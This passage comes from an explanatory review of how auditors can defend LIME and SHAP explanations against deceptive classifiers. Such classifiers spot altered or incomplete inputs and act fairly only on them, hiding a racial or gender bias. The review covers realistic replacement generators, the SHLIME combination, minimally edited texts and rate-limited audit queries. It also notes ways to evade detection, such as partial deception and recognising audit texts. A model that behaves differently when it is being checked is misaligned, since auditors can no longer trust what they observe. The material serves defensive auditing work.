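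This method would be harder to apply to text for two reasons. First, similarity is harder to measure. Two loan applicants are similar if their ages, incomes and other values are close, but it is less clear which complete review is closest to "not" followed by nine mask tokens. Second, missingness bias can make a classifier's predictions on incomplete texts differ from its predictions on similar complete ones, so the detector could flag a model even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

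Carmichael and Scheirer also note that real inputs may be hard to collect and that thousands of queries to a commercial model can be expensive. They do not consider a company that deceives the auditor only some of the time. Such partial deception would leave fewer inconsistent answers to find.

### More realistic replacements

Another defence makes altered inputs harder to distinguish from real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a table of house sizes and prices. If SHAP keeps the size of a large house but takes the price from a random record, many of the altered records describe large houses with very low prices. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja instead use data generators that learn how features depend on each other, so a large house usually gets a high price.

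They gave the deceptive models the same generators, which makes the test demanding. A defence that works only against an opponent with worse tools would be of little use. They report that the generators made both LIME and SHAP more robust. An older Shapley method called IME was the most robust of all, even without the generators. IME replaces features with values from existing records, whereas the SHAP version in these experiments uses cluster centres, which may not resemble any real record.

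Carmichael and Scheirer describe other methods with the same aim. Neighborhood SHAP draws replacements from records similar to the one being explained, and EMaP alters inputs in ways that better preserve the structure of the data. CLIME restricts LIME to inputs that satisfy a set of rules, but an expert has to write them and the data must be discrete. All three methods weakened the deception in tests, although Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP explains models as well as ordinary SHAP does.

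For text, a language model would have to write the replacements, and its wording may differ from that of the people who use the classifier. A company that studied these texts could learn to tell them apart from users' texts, even if they were grammatical. Conditional and manifold-restricted value functions also aim to keep inputs realistic, and Yeh and colleagues show that their value function resists manipulation through very unlikely inputs.

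### Combining LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score because the two methods fail at different points. LIME keeps exposing the bias until the model detects altered inputs fairly accurately and then fails abruptly, while SHAP weakens earlier but more gradually. They first reproduced this pattern on COMPAS, largely with Slack and colleagues' published code.

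On the same data, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score for recognising altered inputs reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's. The summary of *SHLIME* mentions several combinations, but the reported results cover only the product.

The test favours the combination because the deceptive models were designed for LIME or SHAP alone. If a model misleads LIME but not SHAP, LIME gives the decoy a high score and race a low one, while SHAP does the opposite. The product of the two scores is therefore not high for either feature, and race can still come first. If a model misled both methods, both would give race a low score. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a model to deceive the combination, so their comparison with LIME and SHAP is not entirely fair.

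Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores also creates problems. If LIME gives race a score of exactly zero, as in Slack and colleagues' example, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value. SHAP values can also be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues justify the product by stating that they lie between 0 and 1. The product of two negative scores is positive, so a word that counts against an applicant under both methods would appear to count in the applicant's favour. The products also do not add up to the change in the model's output. On text, where LIME and SHAP both remove words, they may fail together more often than on tabular data, which would reduce the benefit of combining them.

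### Complete and minimally edited texts

Auditors can avoid incomplete inputs by examining the model's decisions on real inputs. The biased COMPAS classifier labelled all African-American defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Counting its real decisions by race would have exposed this, whatever SHAP or LIME showed. Counting decisions would also expose the bias in the hate speech classifier that Balkır and colleagues found to flag most harmless sentences about Muslims.

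Such a count shows that groups receive different decisions but not why. If the women who apply for a job have less experience on average than the men, a company can argue that its model responds to experience rather than gender. A more specific test changes one detail in a complete text. In the invented job application, replacing "she" with "he" would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.70. A male applicant could have sent the edited text, so it contains nothing obvious to trigger the model's harmless behaviour. If the model treated such texts fairly, it would also have to treat many real applicants fairly.

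This test covers only the changes that an auditor thinks of. A biography may also reveal gender through a first name, a women's college or a sports team, and the score may not move if the auditor changes only the pronouns. Changing all of these clues takes more work and can alter information that a fair model would use. A careless edit can produce an odd text, such as a biography of a man who took maternity leave, which the model could again treat as a special case.

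*LIME-LLM* automates part of this work by using a language model to fill the selected gaps, writing one fluent variant for each selection of words. According to the paper, controlled rewriting produces more stable and plausible explanations than random removal or unrestricted rewriting. A deceptive model can also produce a stable and plausible explanation, so these qualities are not evidence that the method would expose a hidden bias. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) warns that counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would reverse a decision, can be manipulated too. An auditor may reduce this risk by choosing the edits in advance instead of letting an algorithm search for them.

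Removing single words from a complete text can also help detect a hidden bias. If the model in the job example switched to its unbiased behaviour as soon as any word was missing, the score would jump from 0.20 to about 0.70 even when the missing word was "and". Such jumps for many unimportant words would be suspicious, although missingness bias can cause them too. If the model switched only when many words were missing, removing "she" alone would reveal the bias.

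The auditor's texts also have to reach the model in the same way as ordinary ones. A company could notice hundreds of near-identical applications from one account, even if each looked normal. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend limiting the rate of audit queries to avoid suspicion. The auditor could also compare the model's answers during the audit with its logged decisions on the same complete texts, provided that the logs can be trusted.
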